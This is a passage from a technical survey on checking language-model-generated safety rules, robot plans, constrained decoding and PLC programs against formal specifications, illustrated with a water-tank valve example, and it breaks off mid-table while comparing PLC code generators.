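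About a third of those 75 translations had mistakes in numbers or units, which can produce a rule that nothing could break. "Always level ≤ 400" is correct in centimetres, but if the sensor reports metres, any real tank satisfies it. Rules of the form "if A then B" can also hold trivially when A never happens. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example, "every request is eventually granted", which is true of any run without requests. Similarly, if a broken alarm never sounds, the tank satisfies "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve closes within three minutes".

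Models also use the wrong signals. GPT-4o, an older model tested in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), failed mainly by using proposition names that did not match the ones supplied, or by inventing new ones. A program can reject any name in a formula that is not on the PLC's list of signals. This check does not catch a formula that uses the target level where the requirement meant the measured level, because both are on the list.

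Formulas written by people or generated from templates also contain such errors. Ye, Li and colleagues marked the models against reference formulas, one of which was supposed to keep a robot's gripper within 5 cm of a target but specified a box reaching only 5 mm to each side.

### Checks on a formula, and what they miss

**Example traces.** An engineer can draw a few runs that the rule should accept and a few that it should reject, then evaluate the formula on each. For the tank, a run of 3.75, 3.85, 3.90 m should pass and a run of 3.60, 3.80, 3.95, 4.05 m should fail. This exposes a formula that uses "eventually" instead of "always", which would accept the second run because it starts below 4.0 m. But a formula that applies only for the first three minutes would still classify both runs correctly. Examples reveal only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, so they should include long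 runs, runs that start in unusual states, and values just either side of each limit.

Ye and Yin have a model describe the formula in plain English without seeing the original requirement, so that its description cannot correct a mistake in the formula. The user either accepts the description or explains what is wrong, in which case the translator tries again, for up to ten rounds in all. One user wanted a projector blind to stay closed for five minutes, but the description read "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The formula was right after one correction from the user.

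With this loop, the four strongest models rose from 81–89% to 98–99% and averaged fewer than one correction for every two requirements. In a separate comparison, the two larger models scored about ten points lower when the translator was only prompted to try again, so the content of the corrections mattered. A very small model barely improved because it could not act on the corrections.

In most of these tests another language model played the user, and "accuracy" meant that this model had accepted the formula. Experts who audited 634 accepted formulas found five wrong. A simulated user also has a precise requirement from the start. In 280 sessions with real people, the four strongest models produced a formula that the person accepted in 154 of 160 attempts, but acceptance only shows that the person was satisfied with the description.

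An English description of a formula can reintroduce the ambiguity that the formula was supposed to remove. In a calibration test, the automatic judge wrongly accepted a formula whose description left the grouping of "and" and "or" unclear. Similarly, "Close the valve if the level is high and the outlet is shut or the operator is away" has two readings, so a user may approve one while the formula contains the other. Bayat and colleagues produce their description with fixed grammatical templates, which is clumsier but safer than a free paraphrase. People reviewed the suspect language-model paraphrases in the group's test set and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases.

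**Consistency tests.** A solver can find some faults in a formula without knowing what the rule was meant to say. *MightyPPL* (2025) lists three: a part that is always true or never true, a part that the other parts already imply, and a part that could be replaced with "false" without making the whole rule any stricter. A solver can also detect conflicting rules, such as "always at most 4.0 m" and "reach 4.2 m before each weekend". *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip security, cites a test for rules that hold trivially in a particular system. The test replaces one part of the formula with "true", then with "false". If the system gets the same verdict both times, that part has no effect.

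Such a warning doesn't always mean the rule is faulty, since a well-run tank may never trigger its alarm rule. A solver will also accept "always at most 4.5 m", even though the rule is wrong, because it is consistent and meaningful.

Agreement between several translations of a rule is weak evidence that they are correct. In Newcomb and Ochoa's tests, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on first attempts but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same rule in different forms. A solver can recognise equivalent forms, which makes the comparison fairer. But all six models tended to misread the manual override requirement in the same way, so agreement would have made the wrong translation look correct.

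**Human approval.** The last check is usually approval by a person, who may not understand the formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found several recurring misconceptions in how people read LTL. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports human tests in which temporal logic specifications were not inherently easy to interpret and experts overestimated how easy they were. An approver should therefore see the description and the example traces beside the formula. Even then, the approver can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down, because it appears in none of the three.

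For a rule that protects people, it makes sense for an engineer to write the formula and for the language model to test it by proposing runs that satisfy the formula but that a plant operator would reject.

### STeP

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole chain to control a robot. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads an instruction, looks at the scene and writes one STL formula for the task. It builds the formula from a fixed library of basic statements, such as "grasped" or "placed". The software splits the formula into stages and copies every "always" rule into each stage, so that a rule such as "keep away from the vase" still applies after the robot has picked something up. A conventional controller plans the movement and recalculates it ten times a second. If a safety rule's robustness score falls too low or a stage runs out of time, the language model receives the recent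 scores and writes a new plan.

Torshizi and colleagues built a benchmark of 49 simulated tasks with extra constraints: 23 about space, 11 about timing, 8 about order and other logic, and 7 that combine these. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task and kept every constraint. The comparison includes SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, and a version of STeP in which the language model wrote the controller's cost function directly instead of writing a formula.

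| System | Finished the task | Broke a constraint | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| STeP without STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The version without STL finished so few tasks that much of the gain in safe success comes from finishing more of them. The fall in violations from 55% to 20% is better evidence that the formulas improve safety. STeP broke none of the logical constraints, but it broke about a quarter of those on space and timing. The published results do not separate cases where the formula was wrong from cases where the robot failed to follow a correct one.

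The design allows the second kind of failure. The controller minimises a sum in which robustness is one term, alongside the effort of moving and the distance from the planned path, so a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh a broken rule. The controller also plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline has little influence until it is close. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can wait when it is early but has limited ability to catch up when it is late.

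Other tests show how reliable the language model's interpretations are. On a separate benchmark that moves objects or changes the task, STeP succeeded in 54% to 89% of attempts in five of the six settings, where no competing system exceeded 38%. It succeeded in 16% of attempts in the sixth, where the new wording changed the goal itself, for example from opening something to turning it on. In another test, a ketchup bottle blocked a drawer that the robot had been told to close. STeP identified the problem and succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 of 20 when the model received no record of the earlier failure.

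In simulation, STeP read the objects' positions directly from the simulator. On a real robot arm, it had to find them with a camera, but it still outperformed the version without STL in all four kinds of task, by as much as 45 percentage points when handling fragile objects. An 80% rate is a good result for a research robot, but a system that breaks one constraint in five is too unreliable to be the only protection for a person standing nearby.

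*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a robot model to take an STL formula as an extra input. In simulated drone flights, this raised the share of runs that satisfied the formula by 25 to 41 percentage points, with almost no loss of performance on the original task. The formula influences the model's choice of action, but nothing prevents the drone from violating it.

### Rules about meaning and context

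A household robot should not leave something fragile where it may fall. An engineer could try

G (if fragile and released then distance_to_edge ≥ 0.10)

A camera can measure 10 cm but not "fragile", and the rule would accept a wine glass in the middle of a wobbling pile of books. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses the term semantic safety for such common-sense constraints. It argues that listing them all is infeasible, and that it is extremely hard even to define a set of variables that captures both the physics of a scene and its meaning. Semantic rules also tend to depend more on context, and more time tends to pass between breaking the rule and the harm. The delay alone is manageable when the harm can be calculated in advance, as at the tank, where the mistake comes two minutes before the overflow. There is no similar calculation to predict that a glass left on a pile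 of books will break an hour later.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot can keep its arm well clear of the pitcher, as its rule requires, and still pull the pitcher to the floor. In another example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and somebody interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a pale chair. The rule "Do not touch the chair with this cloth until the cloth is clean" is easy to write with the until operator, but the robot has to know whether the cloth is clean. Its log may wrongly record the cleaning as complete, and folds in the cloth may hide the remaining paint.

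*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) proposes keeping the rules as a list of ordinary sentences. A small trained model chooses the rules that apply to the scene, and an inspecting model identifies new rules to add to the list. According to the paper, the selection may include irrelevant rules, omit critical ones or miss a hazard that the list does not yet cover.

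Other proposals have a model turn the scene into a few formal statements. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model uses the robot's camera images to mark regions as safe or unsafe, with statements such as ON(floor) or NEAR(wet_floor_sign). Conventional software then keeps the robot within the safe regions. *From Words to Safety* (2025) instead converts the instructions people give a robot while it works into limits for its low-level safety controls.

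These methods confine the uncertainty to the basic statements. If "fragile" is right, the rest of the formula can be as rigorous as the tank's. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials of the camera-based method on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. They propose keeping a restriction in force until the robot has fresh evidence about the same object. For the cloth, that means a new inspection, because a log entry is not enough.

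When the harm is serious, an engineer can often replace the judgement with a cruder rule that a sensor can check. The tank's inequality does this by assuming the outlet is always shut. A robot could likewise treat every object as fragile and every cup as full, and keep all of them 10 cm from any edge. This rule would rule out some harmless jobs. The robot could also still pull the pitcher off the table, because the rule covers only the objects it puts down.

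## Restricting what the model can output

If a rule is precise enough for a program to check, software can apply it while the model generates its output. Constrained decoding does this by removing forbidden tokens from the options at each step. Developers mostly use it to keep text in the right format, but it can also enforce some physical rules, including the tank's limit of 4.0 m.

### How a mask works

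A grammar is a set of rules that defines which sequences of symbols are valid. A schema does the same for structured data by listing the fields a record must contain and the values each may take. Suppose the tank's model must write its command in JSON, a common text format for structured data, using the form {"valve":3}, where the number can be any whole number from 0 to 4. Constrained decoding then works as follows.

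1. Before the model runs, the software compiles the grammar or schema into a parser, a program that tracks how much of a valid command the output already contains.
2. At each step, the parser finds every token after which the output could still become a valid command. After the colon, these are the digits 0 to 4.
3. The software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero probability. This is the mask.
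4. The softmax renormalises the rest, so that they add up to one again. A token with original probability p_k now has probability p_k / Σ_j p_j, where the sum runs over the allowed tokens only.
5. The software picks a token, either at random or by taking the most probable, and the parser moves on.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early paper on grammar-constrained decoding, notes that the method works with any way of picking each token, but only if the software can access the model's probabilities.

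Step 2 takes some care because tokens rarely match the words and numbers of the grammar. If the model had to write a target level of at most 3.5 m with one decimal place, then after "2." the parser would have to allow any digit, but after "3." only 0 to 5. The parser also has to check a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens at every step. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) presents a method that works out in advance what each token requires of the parser, then finds all allowed tokens in one pass. The model runs almost as fast as it would without a grammar, but each new grammar needs its own preparation. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) keeps this preparation short, for uses where the grammar changes often.

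### Valid commands and suitable commands

If the grammar allows only positions 0 to 4, the model cannot output position 7 or an instruction to disable an alarm, whatever an attacker hides in the operators' notes. The mask guarantees the form of a command, the range of its numbers and the set of permitted actions, but not that the command suits the situation. The grammar does not contain the water level, so it allows position 4 at both 1.0 m and 3.9 m.

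Some providers now apply schemas on their own servers. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced the feature for OpenAI's models, and the company's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that a response will include every required field and only listed values. Other services offer weaker guarantees. Databricks' *Structured outputs* says that the company's service does not enforce limits on length or size, and that deeply nested schemas lower the quality of the output. An engineer should therefore test every limit in a schema with prompts that ask the model to break it. A hosted model may also refuse to answer, and although OpenAI marks refusals so that software can detect them, the PLC still needs a valve position for that minute.

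A masked model can also fail to produce a complete command. Masks usually allow any token that could still lead to a valid ending, however long, so a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested this on function calls, which are structured requests to other software, with a limit of 128 tokens. Even with 16 partial outputs running in parallel, ordinary masking produced valid JSON in only 95.4% of cases. Their mask works backwards from the limit to find which parser states can still reach a complete output in the remaining tokens. With it, every output was valid, and generation took 10% longer than without a mask, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking.

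### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Suppose a model can begin a valve command with "open" or "close". It gives "open" the higher probability, but usually follows it with a percentage, which the grammar does not accept. A tenth of its continuations after "open" are valid, compared with all of those after "close".

| First word | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Probability of a valid command | Correct share of valid commands | Share with masking |
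|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 | 13% | 60% |
| close | 0.4 | 100% | 0.40 | 87% | 40% |

If the model wrote freely and invalid commands were discarded, 13% of the remaining commands would begin with "open", since 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13. Masking allows both first words, because each has at least one valid ending, and leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%. If the software picks "open", the mask then removes the percentages and scales the remaining tenth of the probability up to 100%. Masking therefore opens the valve more than four times as often as discarding invalid commands would, and at temperature zero it opens the valve every time.

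The correct weight for a token is its probability multiplied by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid output. Masking replaces that chance with 1 if any valid ending exists and 0 if none does. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *The Parser Already Knows*. A grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. A model that gives every digit equal probability should produce 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and only zeros can follow it.

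The continuations cause the distortion, so it disappears when the whole command is a single token. Masking the tank's five position tokens gives exactly the model's own probabilities among the allowed positions. A robot model that uses one token per dimension of movement doesn't have this advantage if the rule depends on several dimensions together.

### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the software discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. The shares are then exactly right, but the valve example would take about 2.2 attempts on average (1 / 0.46). *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of attempts. As the model writes, the program records every token that the grammar would have forbidden at each position and subtracts its probability from later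 attempts. In the valve example, 90% of the continuations of "open" are invalid. After the first attempt that starts with "open", the program excludes them, so "open" has a 13% chance and every later attempt succeeds.

They tested this on 1,034 questions that an 8-billion-parameter model had to turn into database queries. Plain masking gave the right result for 52.5% of the questions, and their method did so for 57.8%. Their method needed an average of 1.11 attempts per question, while ordinary rejection sampling needed 2.06 for about the same accuracy. The masked queries were all grammatically valid, so the difference in accuracy between masking and their method came from the content of the queries.

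The method works poorly when the model assigns very little probability to valid outputs. In one test on generating database test files, no exact method obtained 100 valid files from 2,000 attempts by the Qwen models with the grammar in the prompt. A controller with a deadline would have to stop trying at some point and use a fallback.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small statistical model to predict the missing factor, the chance of a valid ending. Its inputs are the parser's state, any half-finished word and the candidate token. For each grammar, training uses 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model and takes at most five minutes. The software then adds the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's score, so the output is still guaranteed to have a valid form. On 14 small grammars, the corrected outputs were four to five times closer to the right distribution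 than masked outputs were, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while a competing method that learned from repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long. The correction helped less consistently with database queries, where plain masking remained the most accurate on one of four.

Dang and colleagues approximate the language model with a simpler statistical model for which they can calculate the chance of a valid ending. This made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the size of the simpler model. Accuracy on database queries rose from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight parallel outputs, but fell from 59.8% to 56.2% with one. *GrammarRL* (2026) makes the correction during training by rewarding the language model for complete outputs that it writes under the mask. This changes the weights, so the owner has to start the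 test record again.

In a plant, avoiding the distortion is usually easier than correcting it. The engineer can avoid it by giving each permitted command its own token and keeping free text out of the command.

### From grammar to movement

A robot's plan needs rules for how tokens form each action and for the sequence of actions. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) enforces these at two separate levels. With this method, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, outperformed much larger models of its time, including GPT-4o, on one benchmark of simulated household tasks. But the rules apply only to symbols, and enforcing a limit on a robot's position or a tank's level requires predicting what each command will do.

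*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) adds such a prediction to the mask. For each action the robot model could choose, a simple model of the robot's motion calculates the next position. The software adds this position to the path so far and, if the extended path breaks an STL rule, sets the action's score to minus infinity.

A softer version leaves every action possible but favours those with a larger safety margin. It replaces each score z with

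z + β exp(αr)

where r is the robustness of the predicted path, and α and β set the strength of the preference. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this helps when the motion model is slightly wrong, because a hard mask may rule out an action that is actually safe. The price is that the robot sometimes chooses an action that the software predicts will break the rule.

They tested both versions on three robot models in simulated homes, with rules such as staying out of certain areas or never returning to a room after leaving it. They compared both with a filter that replaces any action predicted to break the rule with a harmless default, such as turning on the spot. The table averages the results over the three models and four rules, with 200 runs for each combination.

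| Method | Kept the rule | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 76% | 81% |
| Filter with a default action | 100% | 71% |
| Hard mask | 100% | 73% |
| Soft version | 90% | 78% |

The hard mask did modestly better than the filter in all 12 combinations, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. When a filter blocks an action, the robot turns on the spot, whereas a mask lets it take the model's next choice. Both methods reduced the number of tasks completed.

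The perfect record depends on the motion model. When the experimenters added random errors of about 5% to each forward step and 3% to each turn, the robots broke the rules slightly more often. The method also needs accurate information about the robot's location, and someone has to write the rules using quantities the motion model predicts.

### The tank at 3.75 m

SafeDec's hard mask checks only one step ahead. Suppose the tank's level is 3.75 m, the valve has just spent a minute at position 2, and the model gives positions 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The valve cannot move to position 0 this minute because it closes by only one position at a time. The recoverability mask uses the inequality from the previous section, which rules out positions 3 and 4 at 3.75 m.

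| Position | Model's probability | After a next-step mask | After a recoverability mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The next-step mask removes no positions, since none brings the water above 4.0 m within a minute. The model therefore has a 0.7 probability of choosing a position that leads to an overflow if the outlet stays shut. The recoverability mask removes any such position and divides the remaining probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, by 0.3 so that they sum to 1.

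If the model chooses position 3, the level reaches 3.90 m. The next-step mask then allows only position 2, which brings the water to exactly 4.00 m. At that point the lowest available position is 1, which would raise the level to 4.05 m, so the mask forbids every available position.

The soft version would not solve this either if it looked only one minute ahead. With α = 1 and β = 10, it would move some probability towards the lower positions but leave 44% on positions 3 and 4.

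### The least-changed distribution

Yüksel and Aksaray, whose method simulates each action followed by a backup policy, set the correction out as an optimisation problem. Let p(a) be the probability that the robot model gives to action a, and let S be the set of actions from which the simulated path satisfies the rule. The method looks for the distribution π that minimises the KL divergence

Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / p(a))

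on condition that all of its probability lies on actions in S. The sum is zero if π equals p and grows as they move apart.

They solve this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. The solution removes every action outside S and divides the remaining probabilities by their total P, as an ordinary mask does, which gives q(a) = p(a)/P for allowed actions. For any π that uses only allowed actions, the sum above equals the KL divergence of π from q, minus ln P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q minimises the sum. Since the masking is the same as in SafeDec, the improvement comes from the test that decides which actions are allowed.

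The calculation also gives the size of the change, −ln P. For the tank at 3.75 m, P is 0.3 and the change is 1.20. If the mask had removed only 5% of the probability, the change would have been 0.05.

The guarantee works step by step. If the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the start, at least one action is allowed, the one the backup policy would take. Whichever allowed action the robot takes, the backup policy can still satisfy the rule from the next state, so the robot again has an allowed action. This continues until the robot has satisfied the rule, provided that the simulation matches the real robot exactly. The method also needs a map of the walls and of every area the rule mentions.

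In one demonstration, a robot received the instruction "find an alarm clock" in a house with one clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a rule, it went straight to the bedroom. When the same robot model received the same instruction under a rule that required it to recharge and stay out of the bedroom, it charged first and then found the clock in the bathroom.

In the 200-run tests described earlier, the robot had to visit three areas within 180 steps and avoid two others while it looked for a laptop. Every run under the method satisfied this rule, but how often the robot found the laptop depended on both the robot model and the backup policy.

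| Robot model | No restriction | Method with first backup policy | Method with second backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the second backup policy was more cautious and so could satisfy the rule from fewer states, which left the robot model fewer actions to choose from. SPOC learned only by imitating examples, and such models tend to perform poorly in situations their examples don't cover. A mask can create such situations by pushing a robot off its usual path.

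The method stops restricting the model when the rule's time window ends, so the robot in the laptop test could enter a forbidden area at step 181. The tank's rule has no end, and its mask therefore has to run for as long as the model controls the valve.

### Feasible futures

The least-changed distribution is closest to the model's original distribution only for the current step. Over a whole run, it has the same flaw as the grammar mask, because it allows an action if any safe continuation exists, even one the model would almost never choose.

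Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, an October paper on robot models, derive the weight an action should have once the future is taken into account. In the simplest case it is

p(a) × (probability that the model goes on to finish the task safely after a)

The second factor is called the feasible-future mass, and the general version also accounts for rewards and safety costs. This applies the same correction to movement as to "open" and "close", but requires a safe finish instead of a valid sentence. The correction is harder to calculate for movement because a robot's next state also depends on objects it may not have detected.

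An action can pass every immediate safety check and still have a feasible-future mass of zero. Nguyen and colleagues call this a safe dead end. For example, a robot may turn into a corner that its model never finds a way out of. Another controller might escape, so whether the corner is a dead end depends on the model as well as the room. The recoverability mask at the tank checks only whether some sequence of valve positions keeps the water below 4.0 m, so it would let a model hold the valve shut until the tank ran dry.

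Since the exact value is impractical to calculate while a robot is moving, the program VICS-G uses a rough substitute. It normally accepts the model's choice, but when the model repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, or chooses an explicitly prohibited action, VICS-G ranks up to 13 candidates by the model's probability, the predicted safety margin and a score based on recent events.

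In six simulated settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost, a count of harmful contacts and similar events, by between 1.9% and 57.5%. The share of completed tasks stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified model's. An adaptation of SafeDec's soft version had a lower safety cost in every setting, but its completion rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower. The results for the hardest setting, in which robots had to find and fetch objects, were as follows:

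| Method | Completed the task | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 48.8% | 15.1 |
| Adaptation of SafeDec's soft version | 30.8% | 3.0 |
| VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.8 |

The adaptation's cost was low partly because the robot ended attempts early, before it could break anything more. A cost of 10.8 is still far too high for a machine that works near people, and VICS-G guarantees nothing about any single action.

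The score based on recent events made a limited contribution to feasible-future decoding. With that score switched off and everything else unchanged, violations were higher in five of the six settings, but in one setting the robot's task completion rate rose by 3 percentage points. In a separate trial, the program simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, once per attempt. Completions without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2% (from 48 to 52 of 172 attempts), which is too small a difference to settle whether looking ahead is worth the computing time.

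### When the mask has to correct heavily

The mask kept the tank safe for that minute, but the model had put 70% of its probability on unsafe positions, so its preference between the two remaining positions deserves little trust. The two-to-one ratio in favour of position 2 comes from the same scores that put position 4 first. If those scores reflect a misread level or fail to account for the slow valve, the error also affects the choice between the safe positions.

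Position 3 may be a reasonable choice. The tank's rule is cautious and assumes that the outlet is shut, but the model's input may include a note that customers will be drawing a lot of water. The removed probability measures how much the model and the rule disagree, and someone has to examine the cases to find out which is wrong.

The software should log the probabilities before the mask is applied as well as the position it finally chose. Otherwise the log will show only safe positions, even if the model would have chosen an unsafe one in most of the difficult minutes, and nobody will learn how much the plant depends on the mask. With these logs, the owner can track the average probability that the mask removes when the water is above 3.5 m. A rise from 5% to 40% after an update would be a good reason to return to the previous version, even if no unsafe command got through.

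The software can easily avoid some heavy correction by calculating the permitted positions first and listing them in the prompt, so that the model takes them into account in its reasoning. Otherwise, if the model writes an explanation before its command, the explanation may support position 4 and the model may then output position 2 because of the mask, which would mislead an operator who reads the log. With a hosted model, the owner can also send a new schema each minute that lists only the permitted positions. At 3.75 m, with the valve at 2, these would be 1 and 2.

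If the model still favours outputs that break the rule, the owner can retrain it. Wang and colleagues first trained their robot model on demonstrations that satisfied the formula, then on matched pairs of paths in which only one path satisfied it. A model trained this way should need less correction, but the mask is still necessary.

### When no token is allowed

If the mask removes every token, the total in step 4 is zero and the software cannot renormalise, so designers have to decide in advance what the system does then. Yüksel and Aksaray's program switches to the backup policy. VICS-G keeps the model's original choice when no candidate passes its checks, which suits a research robot that should keep trying but would be the wrong default for controlling a valve.

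The tank's recoverability mask should never be empty, since closing the valve by one position is always safe from a recoverable state. An empty mask therefore means an assumption has failed. The valve may have stuck, the sensor may have jumped, or water may be entering from somewhere else. For example, if the level reads 3.95 m after a minute at position 3, the lowest available position is 2, which would raise the level to 4.10 m. The PLC should then close the valve as fast as it can, raise an alarm and ignore the model until a person has found the cause. The high-level switch remains available in case closing the valve isn't enough.

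A mask can also become empty because two rules conflict. If the plant must keep the valve at position 2 or higher during a fire to supply the hoses, and the level is 3.9 m, no position satisfies both that rule and the 4.0 m limit. The owner has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, rather than leave the choice to the mask or the model, and the PLC's program must include that decision.

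## Checking generated programs and plans before they run

While a language model chooses valve positions, the mask has to be right every minute. An engineer can avoid this by having the model write a program or plan in advance. A checker compares it with the safety rule, and a conventional machine runs the version that passes. The model is not running when the water reaches 3.8 m, so its random draws, response time and supplier updates no longer matter.

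### Why the author can be unreliable

A checker is sound if every program it accepts satisfies the specification. With a sound checker, the author's error rate affects how many attempts are needed but not whether the accepted program is safe. A model that writes correct valve logic one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, and the accepted program meets the specification just as an expert's would. Mathematicians use checkers in the same way. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" describes an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a certain logic problem is. OpenAI released it in October 2026 with a proof that had been checked by the program Lean.

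The model's quality matters again when the checker can be wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program but lets through 1% of the faulty ones. If half of the model's programs are correct, about 1% of the accepted programs are faulty. That share rises to about 8% if one in ten is correct, and to about 50% if one in a hundred is. Ordinary tests can also let faulty programs through, so a weak model with a good test suite is much riskier than the same model with a sound checker.

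### From a requirement to a formal model

The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages for programming PLCs. Language models usually write Structured Text, which resembles Pascal. Many safety interlocks use ladder diagram, which represents the logic as a relay circuit.

1. An engineer writes the requirement in English for the model and as a formal rule for the checker.
2. The model writes the program.
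3. A compiler rejects malformed code. *AutoPLC* (2024) feeds the PLC vendor's own error messages back to the model, which fixes faulty declarations first because one missing declaration can cause many later errors.
4. A translator turns the program into a formal model, an endless loop whose body is one scan. At the start of each scan, every input takes any value its type allows. Stored variables keep their values from the previous scan. At the end of the scan, an assertion states the rule.
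5. A model checker searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the assertion. If there is one, it returns a counterexample, which lists the inputs and variables scan by scan.
6. The language model reads the counterexample, changes the program and returns it to step 3.

Any change to the program, however small it looks, invalidates earlier check results. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that discards every result after an edit, allows two repairs for each kind of check, and reports the task as incomplete if a check still fails.

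### A counterexample at the tank

Suppose the model returns the lines below for the tank, and the PLC runs them once a minute. Levels are in centimetres, and position k adds 5k cm a minute. `request` is a position from 0 to 4, which could come from an operator, a conventional controller or another language model.

```
pos := MAX(request, valve - 1);   (* valve closes one position a minute *)
IF level + 5*pos > 400 THEN
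    pos := MAX(valve - 1, 0);     (* too high: close as fast as possible *)
END_IF;
valve := pos;
```

The program compiles, allows for the slow valve and appears to enforce the limit. To check it, the engineer adds a model of the tank, which runs after each scan:

```
level := level + 5*valve - outflow;
```

Here `outflow` can be any amount from zero upwards that the tank can supply. The rule is that `level` never exceeds 400. Starting with the valve shut, the checker can return this counterexample, in which the outflow is zero:

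| Minute | Level at start | Valve before | Request | The program's test | Valve after | Level at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 0 | 4 | 375 + 20 = 395, allowed | 4 | 395 |
| 2 | 395 | 4 | 0 | 395 + 15 = 410, too high | 3 | 410 |

In the second minute, the request is to shut the valve, but the tank still overflows because the program checks only the next minute's level.

A language model might respond to this trace by forbidding position 4 above 370 cm. The checker would then return a longer counterexample, in which position 3 at 375 cm takes the water to 390, 400 and 405 cm as the valve closes. The proper repair replaces `5*pos` with `5*pos*(pos+1)/2`, which is the total rise until the valve is shut, as in the earlier section on rules. The test then gives 425 cm in the first minute, and the valve stays shut.

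### Bounded checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking joins k copies of the scan end to end and turns them into one formula. A solver then looks for starting values and inputs that break the rule somewhere in those k scans. For the faulty valve program, the solver finds the overflow once the bound is raised from one scan to two. If the solver finds no violation, the result covers only the first k scans of a PLC program that may run for years.

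Proving that a rule holds for every future scan requires another method, such as k-induction, which *ESBMC-PLC+* describes in two parts. The base case is a bounded check that the rule holds for the first k scans. The inductive step shows that whenever the rule has held for k scans in a row, it also holds at the next one. Together they prove the rule for any number of scans.

The inductive step can start from any state, including states the plant never reaches. For the repaired valve program, one such state has the water at 395 cm and the valve at position 4. The program never allows that combination, but the rule "at most 400 cm" doesn't exclude it. From there the valve closes to position 3 and the water reaches 410 cm, so the step fails for k = 1. It also fails for k = 3, because water that starts at 371 cm with the valve at position 4 rises to 386, 396 and then 401 cm.

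The step succeeds with k = 4, given that the valve position is always between 0 and 4. Four safe levels followed by an overflow would require the valve to have started closing from position 5.

The engineer can also make the proof easier by strengthening the rule to

level + 5 × valve × (valve − 1) / 2 ≤ 400

This is the condition for a recoverable state, in centimetres. It excludes the impossible starting states, and one scan of the repaired program preserves it, so k = 1 is enough.

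That choice can decide whether a tool finds a proof. ESBMC-PLC is a version of the general-purpose model checker ESBMC that reads ladder diagrams. According to *ESBMC-PLC*, a correction that removed a wrong verdict from ESBMC also limited its inductive step to proving rules that one scan preserves. It would therefore fail to prove the plain 400 cm rule for any k, although the stronger rule has the form it needs. In tests on two families of programs whose rules depended on a longer history, the tool found every planted fault, including one that took 47 scans to appear, but proved none of the correct versions. The model checker NuSMV, which instead computes the set of reachable states, proved all of them.

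### How often generated programs pass

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline that raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72% and experts' ratings of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The test programs came from a standard library, which the models may have seen in training. In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) split the work among several language-model agents, verified the code itself and built a benchmark with formal specifications.

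Tu and colleagues compared these systems on a corrected version of that benchmark, which has 117 tasks and 607 formal properties. They ran each system with the same seven language models and evaluated the results with a model checker that the systems could not use.

| System | Mean pass rate | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 13.7–44.4% |
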